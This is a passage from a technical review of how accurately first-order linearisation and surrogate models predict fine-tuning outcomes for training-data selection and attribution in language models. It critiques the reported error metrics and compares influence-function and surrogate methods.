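|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 9 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 70 | 8-fold |
| BERT-Base | 3 | 5 | 9 | 30 | 50 | 17-fold |
| GPT-2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 30 | 50 | 25-fold |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 0.3 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 50 | 167-fold |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 | 50 | 71-fold |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 40 | 44-fold |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 17-fold |

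(A second table in the same paper swaps the 0.05% figures for GPT-Neo and TinyLlama, so one of the two tables has them the wrong way round.)

The right-hand columns matter most because they cover the distances at which fine-tuning ends. Subset models finished 0.19% from the checkpoint on average with LoRA and 0.25% with all weights trainable. At 0.25%, eleven of the twelve models have an $R$ between 0.004 and 0.007, so the linearised model is off by 6% to 8% of the output. For Llama-3-8B, the error is about 2%. The table stops at the average distance for full fine-tuning, so it has no figure for runs that went further.

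The growth of $R$ with distance helps check what $R$ measures. If the endpoint error comes from roughly constant curvature, it grows with the square of the distance, and $R$ grows with the fourth power. Increasing the distance fivefold should then multiply $R$ by $5^4=625$, but across the twelve models $R$ grows by a factor of about 8 to 170. The last step, from 0.20% to 0.25%, should multiply $R$ by $1.25^4\approx2.4$, but for OPT-1.3B $R$ grows 50-fold. To produce that jump along a single line, the endpoint error would have to grow with about the ninth power of the distance.

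So for most of these models, $R$ at first grows more slowly than the fourth-power rule implies, and then faster. The rule assumes that the weights move in a fixed direction, but real training runs change direction. Models that ended 0.25% away may also have trained for longer, or on subsets that conflicted more with the checkpoint, than models that ended 0.20% away. If so, the displacements in different columns differ in kind as well as length, and we can't read the table as a curve showing where the approximation breaks down.

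Curvature explains part of the error. Li and colleagues mention that adding the second-order term of the expansion reduces it further, though they give no figures. They use the first-order expansion because the second-order term requires products with the matrix of second derivatives, which take much more computation.

### A similar error at forty times the distance

In the Grad-TAG paper, Li and colleagues ran the same kind of test over much larger distances. They trained BERT jointly on 26 sentence-classification tasks and T5-Base on 100 tasks, then fine-tuned each checkpoint on 100 random subsets.

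| Distance | BERT | T5-Base |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0000036 | 0.0000038 |
| 3% | 0.000030 | 0.000032 |
| 5% | 0.00022 | 0.00063 |
| 7% | 0.00099 | 0.0014 |
| 10% | 0.0051 | 0.0041 |

BERT's $R$ is about 0.005 here at a distance of 10%, whereas in the GradEx experiments it was 0.005 at 0.25%. The difference is larger at short distances, with $R$ at 1% about 800 times smaller than the GradEx figure for BERT at 0.20%, although the weights have moved five times as far.

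Part of the gap may come from the reference norm. The GradEx paper is also inconsistent about which weights were trained. According to its appendix, all the weights of BERT, RoBERTa, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 were fine-tuned, but the table caption attributes the small distances to LoRA.

T5's 100 tasks were also much more alike than GLUE's, since they were 100 different instructions for one classification dataset. A checkpoint trained on all of them has little left to learn from any ten, but AdamW keeps moving the weights. Much of that movement may barely affect the output. Even a long displacement gives a tiny $R$ if the output hardly changes, because the linearised model then has little change to get wrong. GLUE's tasks range from judging grammar to detecting paraphrases, so training on three of them could move a joint checkpoint in a direction that does change its outputs.

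Neither paper has the measurements to decide between these explanations. Until the question is settled, a rule such as "linear within 0.25%" or "linear within 10%" describes only the experiment it came from, and a developer can't assume the same distance is safe for another model, or even for the same model with different tasks.

### Adapters on models of up to 34 billion weights

Li and colleagues tested EnsembleLoRA's expansion around the pretrained model with LoRA and adapter tuning, on both ordinary models and models with frozen weights quantised to four bits. Each subset consisted of three randomly chosen language-understanding datasets. For models of up to 34 billion weights, they report errors below 1% without quantisation and below 3% with it.

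Their detailed figures vary more. This table gives $R$ at distances of 0.05% and 0.25% of the whole model's norm, again in units of 0.0001.

| Model | LoRA | LoRA, quantised | Adapter | Adapter, quantised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.1 to 54 | 1.7 to 22 | 89 to 700 | 70 to 150 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.7 to 52 | 2.0 to 17 | 140 to 750 | 150 to 400 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.45 to 1.4 | 1.0 to 4.3 | 35 to 69 | 0.007 to 0.011 |
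| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3 to 5 | 12 to 130 | 0.013 to 0.029 | 0.030 to 0.091 |
| Llama-2-13B | 25 to 230 | 29 to 68 | 0.008 to 0.015 | 0.018 to 0.025 |

A value of 100 in the table means 1%. LoRA on the 13-billion-weight model exceeds 1% at the largest distance, with an $R$ of 0.023. Adapter tuning on the two smallest models reaches 0.07, an error of about 26% of the output. Those models normally move less than 0.25%, but the 3-billion-weight model has an $R$ of 0.014 even at 0.05%, the average distance its adapters moved. The headline figure of 1% therefore doesn't hold for every model, even at typical distances.

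Some of the very small values are harder to explain than the large ones. With adapter tuning at 0.25%, $R$ is about 26,000 times smaller for the 8-billion-weight Llama than for the 3-billion-weight one. For GPT-J, quantising the frozen weights cuts $R$ more than 5,000-fold, but rounding weights to four bits should not make a network thousands of times closer to linear. The adapters in those runs may have hardly changed the output. In the 8- and 13-billion-weight models, the adapter residuals also grow too slowly with distance. They roughly double over a fivefold increase, whereas constant curvature would multiply them by 625.

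The LoRA figures for Llama-3.1-8B match the GradEx row for Llama-3-8B in all five averages and all five error bars, even though the two experiments used different datasets, subset sizes and expansion points. Independent experiments would almost never agree that closely, so we should count the two sets of figures as one measurement, and it's unclear which experiment it belongs to.

### Joint training and the size of the error

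The GradEx paper also compares the two expansion points on GPT-Neo-1.3B and TinyLlama. At a distance of 0.25%, expanding around the pretrained model gives an error $R$ of 0.04 for GPT-Neo and 0.07 for TinyLlama. Expanding around the jointly trained checkpoint gives 0.005 for both. Li and colleagues conclude that joint training makes the approximation significantly better.

The advantage is less consistent at shorter distances. For GPT-Neo, joint training cuts $R$ by a factor of about three at distances from 0.10% to 0.20%. For TinyLlama, it cuts $R$ twentyfold at 0.10%, but the two expansion points give the same $R$ at 0.15%, and the pretrained model gives a slightly lower $R$ at 0.20%.

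Comparing the two checkpoints at equal distances may also exaggerate the benefit of joint training. The pretrained model has not yet learned the tasks, so a given displacement probably changes its output more. If the linearised model misses the same share of a larger change, $R$ is larger. Subset models also end at different distances from the two checkpoints, so a developer choosing between the checkpoints needs the error at the distances fine-tuning reaches from each.

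### Newer models, and an error that doesn't vanish

In the branching-network study, Li and colleagues fine-tuned four language models with LoRA on written versions of twelve graph algorithms, such as finding the shortest path between two points. Two of the models, Qwen-3-1.7B and Qwen-3-14B, date from 2025 and are the newest in these tests. The expansion point was a checkpoint trained on all the tasks, and distances are relative to the LoRA adapter alone. Each table cell gives the reported $R$ in units of 0.001, averaged over 50 subsets. The values in brackets come from a simple curve explained below.

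| Distance | Qwen-3-1.7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-14B | CodeLlama-34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4% | 5.5 (4.9) | 4.9 (4.9) | 2.1 (2.0) | 2.0 (2.0) |
| 6% | 11 (9.3) | 5.5 (5.3) | 2.5 (2.1) | 2.1 (2.1) |
| 8% | 23 (21) | 7.1 (6.5) | 2.6 (2.4) | 2.4 (2.3) |
| 10% | 46 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

Li and colleagues summarise these results as errors below 5%, generally smaller for larger models. An $R$ of 0.046 means that the linearised model is off by about 21% of the output, and an $R$ of 0.0027 means that it is off by about 5%.

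The figures for CodeLlama barely change as the distance grows fivefold, which looks like excellent linearity. The error $R$ should fall to zero as the distance does, because the linearised model and the network are identical when the weights haven't moved, but it levels off near 0.002.

The bracketed values assume that $R$ is a constant plus a term that grows with the fourth power of the distance. The figures at 2% and 10% set the constant and the term's coefficient, and the resulting curve comes close to most of the three remaining figures for each model. This is consistent with ordinary curvature plus an error that doesn't depend on distance. At 10%, curvature would account for nearly all of $R$ for Qwen-3-1.7B but only about a quarter for CodeLlama, or an error of 2.6% of the output. The pattern is only suggestive, because the spread between subsets is wide (for CodeLlama at 2%, it is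 nearly as large as the average).

The curve also roughly fits the BERT and GPT-2 results in the GradEx table. It fits OPT-1.3B badly, giving 0.002 at a distance of 0.20% when the reported value is 0.0001.

Low-precision arithmetic could produce an error that doesn't depend on distance, but rounding the final output to bfloat16 would contribute at most about 0.000015 to $R$. Rounding could explain a floor of 0.002 only if errors built up through the layers. The runs that ended closest to the checkpoint may also have moved in directions with more curvature.

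The developer could separate these possibilities by taking one fine-tuned model, with displacement $z$, and measuring the endpoint error at $\theta^\ast+z$, $\theta^\ast+z/2$ and $\theta^\ast+z/4$. If curvature is responsible, each halving of the displacement cuts the error by a factor of about four. If the error stops falling, something else is contributing. The test needs no further training, and it keeps the direction fixed, whereas the direction varies in the published tables.

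Li and colleagues also report that freezing the first three layers brought $R$ below 0.0006. We would expect this if curvature builds up as a change passes through many layers. However, freezing layers also limits how much fine-tuning can change the output, and a smaller change lowers $R$ on its own.

### What the residual rewards

Many of these puzzles arise because $R$ divides by the squared output. This measures the error relative to the size of the output, but the estimator has to predict how the output changes.

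Suppose a model's output on some example is 1.00 at the checkpoint and 0.98 after fine-tuning, and the linearised model predicts 0.99. The linearised model has missed half of the change, but $R=0.01^2/0.98^2\approx0.0001$. Predicting no change would give $R\approx0.0004$. Both scores would look good in the tables above.

None of those tables includes the score for a baseline that predicts no change. Without it, we can't tell whether a small $R$ means the linearised model predicts fine-tuning well or fine-tuning barely changed the output. This matters most for a jointly trained checkpoint, because joint training is meant to leave little for fine-tuning to change.

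A better measure divides by the squared change:

$$\rho=\frac{\sum_x\left(h(x;\theta_S)-\bar h(x;\theta_S)\right)^2}{\sum_x\left(h(x;\theta_S)-h(x;\theta^\ast)\right)^2}.$$

A perfect prediction scores 0, and predicting no change scores 1. A score above 1 is worse than not using the gradients. In the example, $\rho$ is 0.25. Summing over the examples before dividing keeps the ratio finite even if one example's output does not change. The measure takes no extra computation, because the estimator has already recorded the output at the checkpoint.

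If outputs change by a typical fraction $c$ of their size, $R$ is roughly $\rho c^2$. An $R$ of 0.005, the usual value at the edge of the GradEx table, can therefore mean very different things:

| Typical change in output | $\rho$ when $R=0.005$ |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2 |
| 7% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| 20% | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.02 |

If fine-tuning changed the outputs by half their size, the linearised model captured nearly all of the change, but if it changed them by only 5%, predicting no change would have been more accurate. The apparent floor of 0.002 for CodeLlama similarly corresponds to an error of 4.5% of the output, so the linearised model is useful only where fine-tuning changes the output by more than that.

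$R$ also depends on where the output's zero point is. Adding 10 to every output doesn't affect the endpoint errors or the changes in output, but it can make $R$ much smaller. Log-odds are zero when the model gives the correct answer a probability of one half, so $R$ is small for answers the model is confident about and can be very large when that probability is near one half.

For example, suppose the linearised model's log-odds are too low by 0.4 on two examples. On the first, the fine-tuned model's log-odds are 6, so it is almost certain of the correct answer. $R$ is 0.004, and the error changes the loss by only 0.001. On the second, the log-odds are 0.5. $R$ is 0.64, and the error changes the loss by 0.17. Averaging the two ratios gives 0.32. Dividing the summed squared errors by the summed squared outputs gives 0.009, which obscures the much larger change in loss on the second example.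 A published $R$ is hard to interpret unless we know which kind of average it is.

The tables also don't separate training examples from examples of the target task. The estimator must be accurate on the target task, where curvature may account for most of the change if the training data have little in common with that task.

Finally, a low $R$, or even a low $\rho$, puts no limit on the solution gap.

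### Kernel regression compared with fine-tuning

Malladi and colleagues came closer to testing the solution gap. They used the pretrained model's gradients to solve the linearised problem as a regression on the neural tangent kernel, then compared its accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning. They tested RoBERTa-base on 14 classification tasks, with a few labelled examples per class.

Kernel regression came close to fine-tuning on several sentiment tasks, including SST-2's film reviews and a set of customer reviews. It fell well short on TREC, where the model sorts questions by the type of answer expected. It also did worse on MNLI and SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The positive results depend on the prompt. Training was often nearly linear when the prompt turned the task into filling in a missing word.

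The pattern fits their theory that training is closest to linear when the pretrained model can already almost solve the task. Judging whether a review is positive takes little more than ordinary word prediction, while deciding whether one sentence implies another is harder for a model of this size from a prompt alone.

They also evaluated the first-order expansion at the fine-tuned weights, as in the endpoint tests above, but measured how much of the improvement from fine-tuning the expansion recovered. They counted recovering at least half as a success. Predicting no change would recover nothing, so this test includes the baseline that $R$ lacks. However, half is a lenient threshold, and accuracy is a coarse measure. Two models can classify the same number of reviews correctly while making different mistakes and assigning quite different probabilities, and the subset loss depends on those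 probabilities.

The experiments are from 2022 and used a model with 125 million weights and very small training sets. They are still useful for identifying which tasks are likely to cause trouble, but much less so for predicting how a model with billions of weights would respond to thousands of open-ended instructions.

### Results that don't involve moving the weights

In their 2026 paper on kernel surrogates, Zhang and colleagues appear to extend the evidence to several more large models. They report approximation errors for models with 7 to 34 billion weights on two tasks, SST-2 and a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up after several people each flip it or leave it alone.

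| Model | SST-2 | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 0.0076 | 0.0065 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 0.0075 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.00077 | 0.0015 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 0.00074 | 0.00085 |

They present these figures as support for expanding the network in its weights. However, SST-2 and the coin puzzle are their tasks for in-context learning, where the model sees a few worked examples in its prompt and its weights stay fixed. Choosing training data becomes choosing which examples to put in the prompt. For this setting, the paper's appendix describes a different expansion, based on the embeddings, which are the vectors that represent the words of the prompt:

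$$h(\phi)\approx h(\phi_0)+\nabla_\phi h(\phi_0)^\top(\phi-\phi_0).$$

Here $\phi_0$ is the embedding of a reference prompt and $\phi$ is the embedding of a prompt with different examples. The expansion predicts how the output changes when the developer swaps the examples. The developer can compute $\phi$ directly from the new prompt, without training.

A network can be nearly linear in its input and strongly curved in its weights, or the reverse. The toy network with output $\theta^2x$ is exactly linear in the input $x$ for any fixed weight, but its linearisation in $\theta$ gets less accurate as $\theta$ moves away from the expansion point. Small errors in the embedding expansion make it useful for choosing prompt examples, but they don't show that fine-tuned models stay near a checkpoint or that the network is linear in its weights over that distance.

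Zhang and colleagues also give relative errors for four broader settings, including 0.51% for the in-context setting, 0.43% for reinforcement learning and 1.02% for a set of image classifiers. The reinforcement learning takes place in Meta-World, a simulation in which a robot arm learns ten tasks such as opening a door or a drawer, so it isn't a test of a language model either.

The fourth setting does use a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It has two layers and learns arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. The error is 2.40%, the largest of the four, with a spread of 2.17 percentage points. We might expect a larger error because the network starts without useful features for the problem and has to develop them. A pretrained language model learning a familiar task has fewer features to develop, so this result is a reason for caution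 mainly when the data teach a model something new.

### Full fine-tuning, long runs and reinforcement learning

The endpoint tests cover a narrow range of training methods. In the GradEx survey, Li and colleagues fully fine-tuned only the four smaller models listed in the appendix and used LoRA for the larger ones. They mention that full fine-tuning gives similar results to LoRA, but the table has no separate figures for it in models with billions of weights. In their distance measurements, they ended each run when the validation loss stopped falling. A developer who trains for a fixed number of epochs may go well past that point.

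The distances also cover a narrow range, stopping at 0.25% in the GradEx table, while Shiromani measured 15% for supervised fine-tuning of Olmo-3-7B. If curvature were constant, a linearised model with an error of 2% of the linear change at a distance of 0.25% would, at 15%, have an error larger than the linear change itself. This isn't a forecast for Olmo, because its fine-tuning would probably go in a different direction, but the published residuals give no reason to expect the linearised model to work there.

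The distances that Shiromani measured for reinforcement learning and DPO fall well inside the range of the GradEx table, but a similar distance doesn't imply a similar linearisation error. The GradEx residuals come from supervised fine-tuning, which moves the weights in different directions, and DPO can change a model's predictions far more than the distance suggests.

A developer can check how well linearisation works for a new training method without building the whole estimator, using the final weights from a handful of real fine-tuning runs on different subsets. For each run, the linear prediction on an example requires the inner product $\nabla h(x;\theta^\ast)^\top z$. Standard software can compute this as a Jacobian–vector product, which takes about as much computation as a few ordinary evaluations of the network and never stores the full gradient. Reporting $\rho$ for each subset,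 on examples of the target task, would show whether the linearised model predicts the changes from fine-tuning. It would also show whether the error is much larger for some subsets than for others, which an average over 50 subsets hides.

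## From small errors to correct attribution

Choosing training data means comparing subsets, so the estimator has to get the differences between their losses right. Let $e(S)=\hat f(S)-f(S)$ be the error in one estimated loss. The estimated effect of adding task $i$ to $S$ is then wrong by $e(S\cup\{i\})-e(S)$. If the two errors have standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $r$, their difference has standard deviation

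$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}.$$

Suppose each estimate is typically off by 2% of the loss. If the errors are uncorrelated, the estimated effect of a task is off by about 2.8% of the loss. A correlation of 0.9 reduces this to 0.9%, and a correlation of 0.99 to 0.3%. The developer can detect a task that changes the loss by 0.5% only if the errors are almost the same for both subsets.

Effects this small are also hard to measure by actually retraining the model. For GPT-2, Vary and colleagues' estimate implies that the noise in a single run is about 0.6 times the spread of losses between random subsets. If 38 tasks had effects of similar size, some helpful and some harmful, the spread between random half-size subsets would be about three times the effect of one task. The noise in one run would then be nearly twice the effect of one task, so the developer would have to average many runs to measure that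 effect.

### How accurate the estimated losses are

Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on data from Alpaca and StrategyQA and compared the resulting losses with GradEx's estimates. StrategyQA is a set of yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and they clustered its training examples into 100 groups, treating each group as a task. They report errors within 1% for all five language models tested.

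However, their error measure is again a squared ratio, $(f(S)-\hat f(S))^2/f(S)^2$, averaged over subsets. It ranges from 0.00024 to 0.0089, and taking the square root gives a typical error of 1.5% to 9.4% of the loss. GPT-2 has the largest errors, at about 9% on StrategyQA and just under 3% on Alpaca. The other four models, including Llama-3-8B, have typical errors of 1.5% to 2.1%.

These figures don't show whether the estimates can distinguish between subsets. Predicting the mean loss for every subset would give an error equal to the spread of the true losses. If those losses vary by 1.7% around their mean, an estimator with a typical error of 1.7% does no better than that constant prediction. If they vary by 5%, the same estimator explains 88% of the variance. GradEx's random subsets each contain three quarters of the tasks, so any two share at least two thirds of their members, and their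 losses may well be similar. Li and colleagues report neither the spread nor the rank correlation between true and estimated losses, although they had both sets of losses for 100 random subsets even with the larger models.

Scoring tasks by random subsets offers some protection against these errors, because each score averages hundreds of estimates and errors that vary independently from subset to subset mostly cancel. With 100 groups, 1,000 subsets and additive effects, a typical error of 1.7% per estimate changes the difference between two groups' contributions by only about 0.2% of the loss. But if including a particular task makes the linearisation worse and this raises the estimated loss each time, the error doesn't cancel, and all of it goes into that task's score.

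Forward selection does not average errors in this way. It compares single estimates and keeps the task with the lowest, which favours tasks whose losses are underestimated by chance. Among 38 equally good tasks with independent errors of 1.6%, the selected task's estimated loss would be about 3.4% too low on average.

### Whether the estimates select good data

A developer may not need exact contributions if the selected data produce a good model. Li and colleagues therefore compared models fine-tuned on the tasks that GradEx selected with models trained on other selections. The first two columns below show results for TinyLlama, fine-tuned on selections from large instruction collections. ToxiGen measures how often a model produces toxic text when prompted to, and TruthfulQA measures how often it identifies the true answer. The other two columns show results for FLAN-T5-Base, fine-tuned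 on selections of worked reasoning. All figures are percentages, averaged over three seeds.

| Training data | ToxiGen (lower is better) | TruthfulQA | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 70.1 | 22.0 | 72.2 | 51.2 |
| All tasks | 69.4 | 23.9 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| DSIR | 68.1 | 24.0 | 64.6 | 61.5 |
| DEFT | 65.7 | 24.4 | 64.8 | 61.8 |
| LESS | 63.9 | 24.5 | 64.9 | 61.9 |
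| Forward selection, real retraining | 58.5 | 27.7 | 67.3 | 63.5 |
| Forward selection, GradEx | 59.4 | 27.3 | 67.1 | 63.3 |
| Random subsets, real retraining | 57.9 | 28.2 | 67.8 | 64.3 |
| Random subsets, GradEx | 58.3 | 27.9 | 67.5 | 63.9 |

DSIR selects text whose short word sequences resemble those of the target, and DEFT selects examples with similar internal features. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes LESS as ranking training examples by the cosine similarity between their loss gradients and the target's, combined over several checkpoints.

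Real retraining beats GradEx in all eight comparisons, but only by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points, so estimation probably makes the results slightly worse. GradEx beats LESS, the strongest of the three methods that need less computation, by 1.4 to 5.6 points. Li and colleagues describe the computation as comparable, but on ToxiGen the random-subset version of GradEx used 18 times as much as LESS. Forward selection with GradEx used 2.7 times as much and still beat LESS by 4.5 points.

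This is the best evidence that the estimates are useful for choosing data. It is weaker evidence that they rank tasks correctly, because many different selections may produce similar models. On CommonsenseQA, every selection method left the model less accurate than it was before fine-tuning, so a low loss does not guarantee a good model. One possible reason is that $f(S)$ measures how well the model predicts the text of worked explanations, while the test measures how often its answers are correct.

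Li and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on 20 groups of addition problems, ten with correct answers and ten with random digits, so they knew which data were bad. GradEx's scores separated the two kinds more clearly than word-sequence, feature or gradient similarity did. This is an easier case than ranking 38 reasonable tasks, though, because wrong answers do a lot of harm.

### Linear in the weights, additive in the data

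A linear surrogate may not fit even perfect estimates of $f(S)$, because task effects may not be additive even in a network that is exactly linear in its weights.

Take a linear network with one weight, starting at 0, and two identical training examples. Each has gradient 1 and residual 1, so each asks the weight to move to 1. The training loss is the sum of their squared errors plus a penalty of $0.1z^2$. With $k$ copies in the training set, the solution is

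$$z=\frac{k}{k+0.1}.$$

This gives a solution of 0.95 with both copies, 0.91 with one and 0 with neither. Removing either copy alone changes the solution by 0.04, but removing both changes it by 0.95. The two leave-one-out scores therefore sum to 0.08, less than a tenth of the examples' combined effect.

A linear surrogate fitted to all four possible subsets gives each copy a contribution of 0.48, roughly the average of its effects with and without the other copy. The surrogate predicts 0.22 with neither copy, 0.69 with one and 1.17 with both, so it is wrong by 0.22 every time. Because the network is linear, solving the regression separately for each subset gives exact answers. The error comes from fitting a linear surrogate to those answers.

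This kind of redundancy is common in fine-tuning data, where many examples teach the same skill. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they started with a target task and a harmful task, then added tasks that each helped the target when paired with it alone. The first two additions improved the result, but the benefit shrank from the third onwards.

### When linear surrogates and influence functions agree

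Zhang and colleagues work out how a linear surrogate relates to influence functions. They represent a subset of the $K$ tasks by a vector $s$, with 1 for each included task and 0 for each omitted one. $F(s)$ is the target loss after training on that subset, and the all-ones vector $s^\star$ represents the full mixture. Fractional entries give a task partial weight, so $F$ has derivatives. The gradient $\nabla F(s^\star)$ is the vector of influence functions at $s^\star$. The matrix of second derivatives, $H_s$, describes how the tasks interact.

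Their Proposition 3.1 assumes that each random subset includes every task independently with probability $p$, and that the third derivatives of $F$ are at most $c_3$. If $\hat\beta$ contains the contributions fitted to $m$ random subsets, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\Big\lVert\hat\beta-\nabla F(s^\star)-(p-1)H_s\mathbf 1-\tfrac{1-2p}{2}\,\mathrm{diag}(H_s)\Big\rVert\lesssim\frac{c_3K^{3/2}}{p}+\sqrt{\frac{K+\log(1/\delta)}{m}},$$

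where $\mathbf 1$ is again the vector of all ones and $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor.

The surrogate's contributions therefore equal the influence functions plus two corrections. The first is needed because random subsets contain only a fraction $p$ of the tasks on average, and the slope of $F$ is different there. The second comes from fitting a straight line through a curve's values at 0 and 1, and it vanishes at $p=\tfrac12$. The right-hand side covers more complicated interactions and the error from sampling a limited number of subsets.

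Corollary 3.2 adds the assumption that interactions are weak, with the largest singular value of $H_s$ at most $c_2$. The two sets of scores then agree up to

$$\lVert\hat\beta-\nabla F(s^\star)\rVert\le c_2\left(\sqrt K+\tfrac12\right)+O\!\left(\frac{c_3K^{3/2}}{p}\right)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{K+\log(1/\delta)}{m}}\right).$$

The conditions fail for the two identical examples. If $F$ is the solution $z$, each copy has an influence of 0.02 at the full mixture, but the surrogate with $p=\tfrac12$ gives it 0.48. The second-order correction only raises 0.02 to 0.04, so nearly all of the disagreement comes from higher-order terms, which the proposition assumes are small. The proposition's bound is also harder to satisfy with more tasks. For 38 tasks, $K^{3/2}$ is 234, so $c_3$ has to be tiny. The proof also assumes that $F$ is known exactly for each sampled subset, with no training noise.

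Zhang and colleagues tested the agreement on the penalised logistic regression for breast-cancer data, using 1,000 subsets of 430 of the 455 training examples. The surrogate's scores correlated at 0.98 with leave-one-out retraining and at 0.96 with the influence functions. This is close to an ideal case, because the model is convex and each subset leaves out only 5% of the data.

### How well the scores predict retrained models

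To capture interactions, Zhang and colleagues replace the linear surrogate with a kernel surrogate, which predicts the loss of a new subset from the losses of similar ones:

$$g(s)=\sum_{i=1}^m\theta_i\exp\left(-\gamma\lVert s-s^{(i)}\rVert^2\right).$$

The squared distance counts the tasks that are in only one of the two subsets. This kernel compares subsets, whereas the neural tangent kernel compares examples. The paper proves that a function of this form can match any pattern of losses exactly, but the construction uses the true loss of every subset, which the developer is trying to avoid computing.

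They then compute the LDS of seven methods in three settings:

| Method | Modular addition | Modular quadratic | SST-2 prompts | Coin-flip prompts | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| TracIn | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| TRAK | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| SOURCE | 0.22 | 0.28 | – | – | 0.27 |
| Bayesian influence functions | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
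| Linear surrogate | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| Kernel surrogate | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

TracIn adds up inner products of training and test gradients over several checkpoints. SOURCE splits training into a few segments and approximates each one. Bayesian influence functions measure how losses vary together when random noise moves the weights.

The kernel surrogate scores highest in every column, but the evidence for the arithmetic and Meta-World columns is weak. For these, Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 subsets and used 40 to fit the surrogates, leaving ten for testing. With ten subsets, the rank correlation of a random ordering has a standard deviation of 0.33. The gap between 0.18 and 0.30 on modular addition is much smaller than that, and the kernel surrogate's score varied by 0.12 between runs. The evidence for the prompt columns is stronger, because they sampled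 200 subsets and used 80 for fitting. By comparison, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) computes the LDS for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text from models retrained on 100 subsets, each with half of the training data.

Overfitting may also partly explain the linear surrogate's poor result in modular arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues divide the problems into 25 groups, so the surrogate has 26 coefficients to fit from 40 subsets. They also test a "degree-1" kernel, which is still linear in the subset but penalises large coefficients. On modular arithmetic, this penalty alone cuts the prediction error from 4.6 to 2.2, compared with 1.5 for the kernel surrogate. On CIFAR-10, the penalty helps little, cutting the error from 4.4 to 3.8. Interactions clearly matter there, since allowing for them between pairs of groups cuts the error to 1.6.

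None of the columns covers fine-tuning a language model (the prompt experiments leave its weights fixed), so a high LDS here does not guarantee a high LDS for subsets of Alpaca.

### Curvature and additivity

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the curvature of the training loss affects how well a linear surrogate works. They trained a two-layer transformer on the modular quadratic task with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and with two methods designed to find flat minima. Sharpness-aware minimisation reduces the worst loss in a small region around the current weights, and the other method reduces the average loss under random noise in the weights. Each random subset contained 90% of the groups.

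Under plain SGD, the curvature rose throughout training and the linear surrogate's LDS fell to 0.01 by the end. Either flatness-seeking method limited the curvature, and the LDS stayed roughly steady. The kernel surrogate remained accurate in all three cases.

The two identical examples suggest why. With a gradient of 0.1 instead of 1, the curvature of their loss is a hundred times smaller. The output after training on both is 0.17. Removing either example changes it by 0.08 and removing both changes it by 0.17, so the effects are nearly additive. In the original, steeper version, one example was enough to fit the data almost completely, so adding the second changed little. Flatness can therefore make data effects more additive even in a network that is linear in its weights. But flatness-seeking methods also change training in other ways, and a small transformer trained from scratch may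 respond differently from a pretrained language model.

### How predictions decay as training continues

Researchers have more often tested gradient-based attribution on single examples. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, showed why long training makes this difficult. They compare two training runs that start from the same weights and differ only in that one gives some examples an extra weight $\varepsilon$. Their Theorem 3 bounds the distance between the two sets of weights after $T$ steps of SGD:

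$$\lVert\theta_{\varepsilon,T}-\theta_{0,T}\rVert\le C\varepsilon E\left(1+e^{2AE}\right).$$

Here $E$ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, $C$ limits how much the extra weight changes the gradient, and $A$ limits how fast the loss and its gradient can change. Influence functions rely on the distance staying proportional to $\varepsilon$ with a bounded constant, but the exponential allows that constant to grow without bound as training continues.

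In their experiments, fine-tuning BERT on SST-2 with 16 examples weighted more heavily made the distance from the original run grow exponentially. They fitted growth rates between 30 and 130 per unit of $E$. At a rate of 100 and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, the distance would multiply by 2.7 every 200 steps.

This exponential growth suggests that the real network was not behaving like its linearisation. In a linearised model with a convex loss, small steps of SGD never drive two runs apart exponentially, because each step on the same batch brings them closer or leaves the distance unchanged, apart from the effect of the extra weight. However, BERT was trained with Adam, not SGD, which may explain some of the growth.

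Schioppa and colleagues then reduced the weight of each of 32 training examples in turn and measured the change in loss on 16 test examples. They kept the batch order fixed so that shuffling could not add noise. For BERT, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was high after a few training steps, but soon fell and stayed near zero. They conclude that influence functions predict the effects of a limited number of further training steps and shouldn't be judged by full retraining.

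Fitting a regression for each subset is more likely to work on large groups of tasks, because it doesn't assume the change in data is tiny, and because a large group has a larger effect, which noise is less likely to hide. But it still relies on gradients from one checkpoint.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested a method that follows the whole training run instead of using one set of weights. To measure an example's actual effect, they removed it from a single training step and replayed the rest of the run. They computed the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss for two versions of the method, one that models AdamW's updates and one that assumes plain SGD.

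| Model and data | Learning rate | Models AdamW | Assumes SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | $10^{-4}$ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | $10^{-5}$ | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Alpaca | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.28 | 0.16 |
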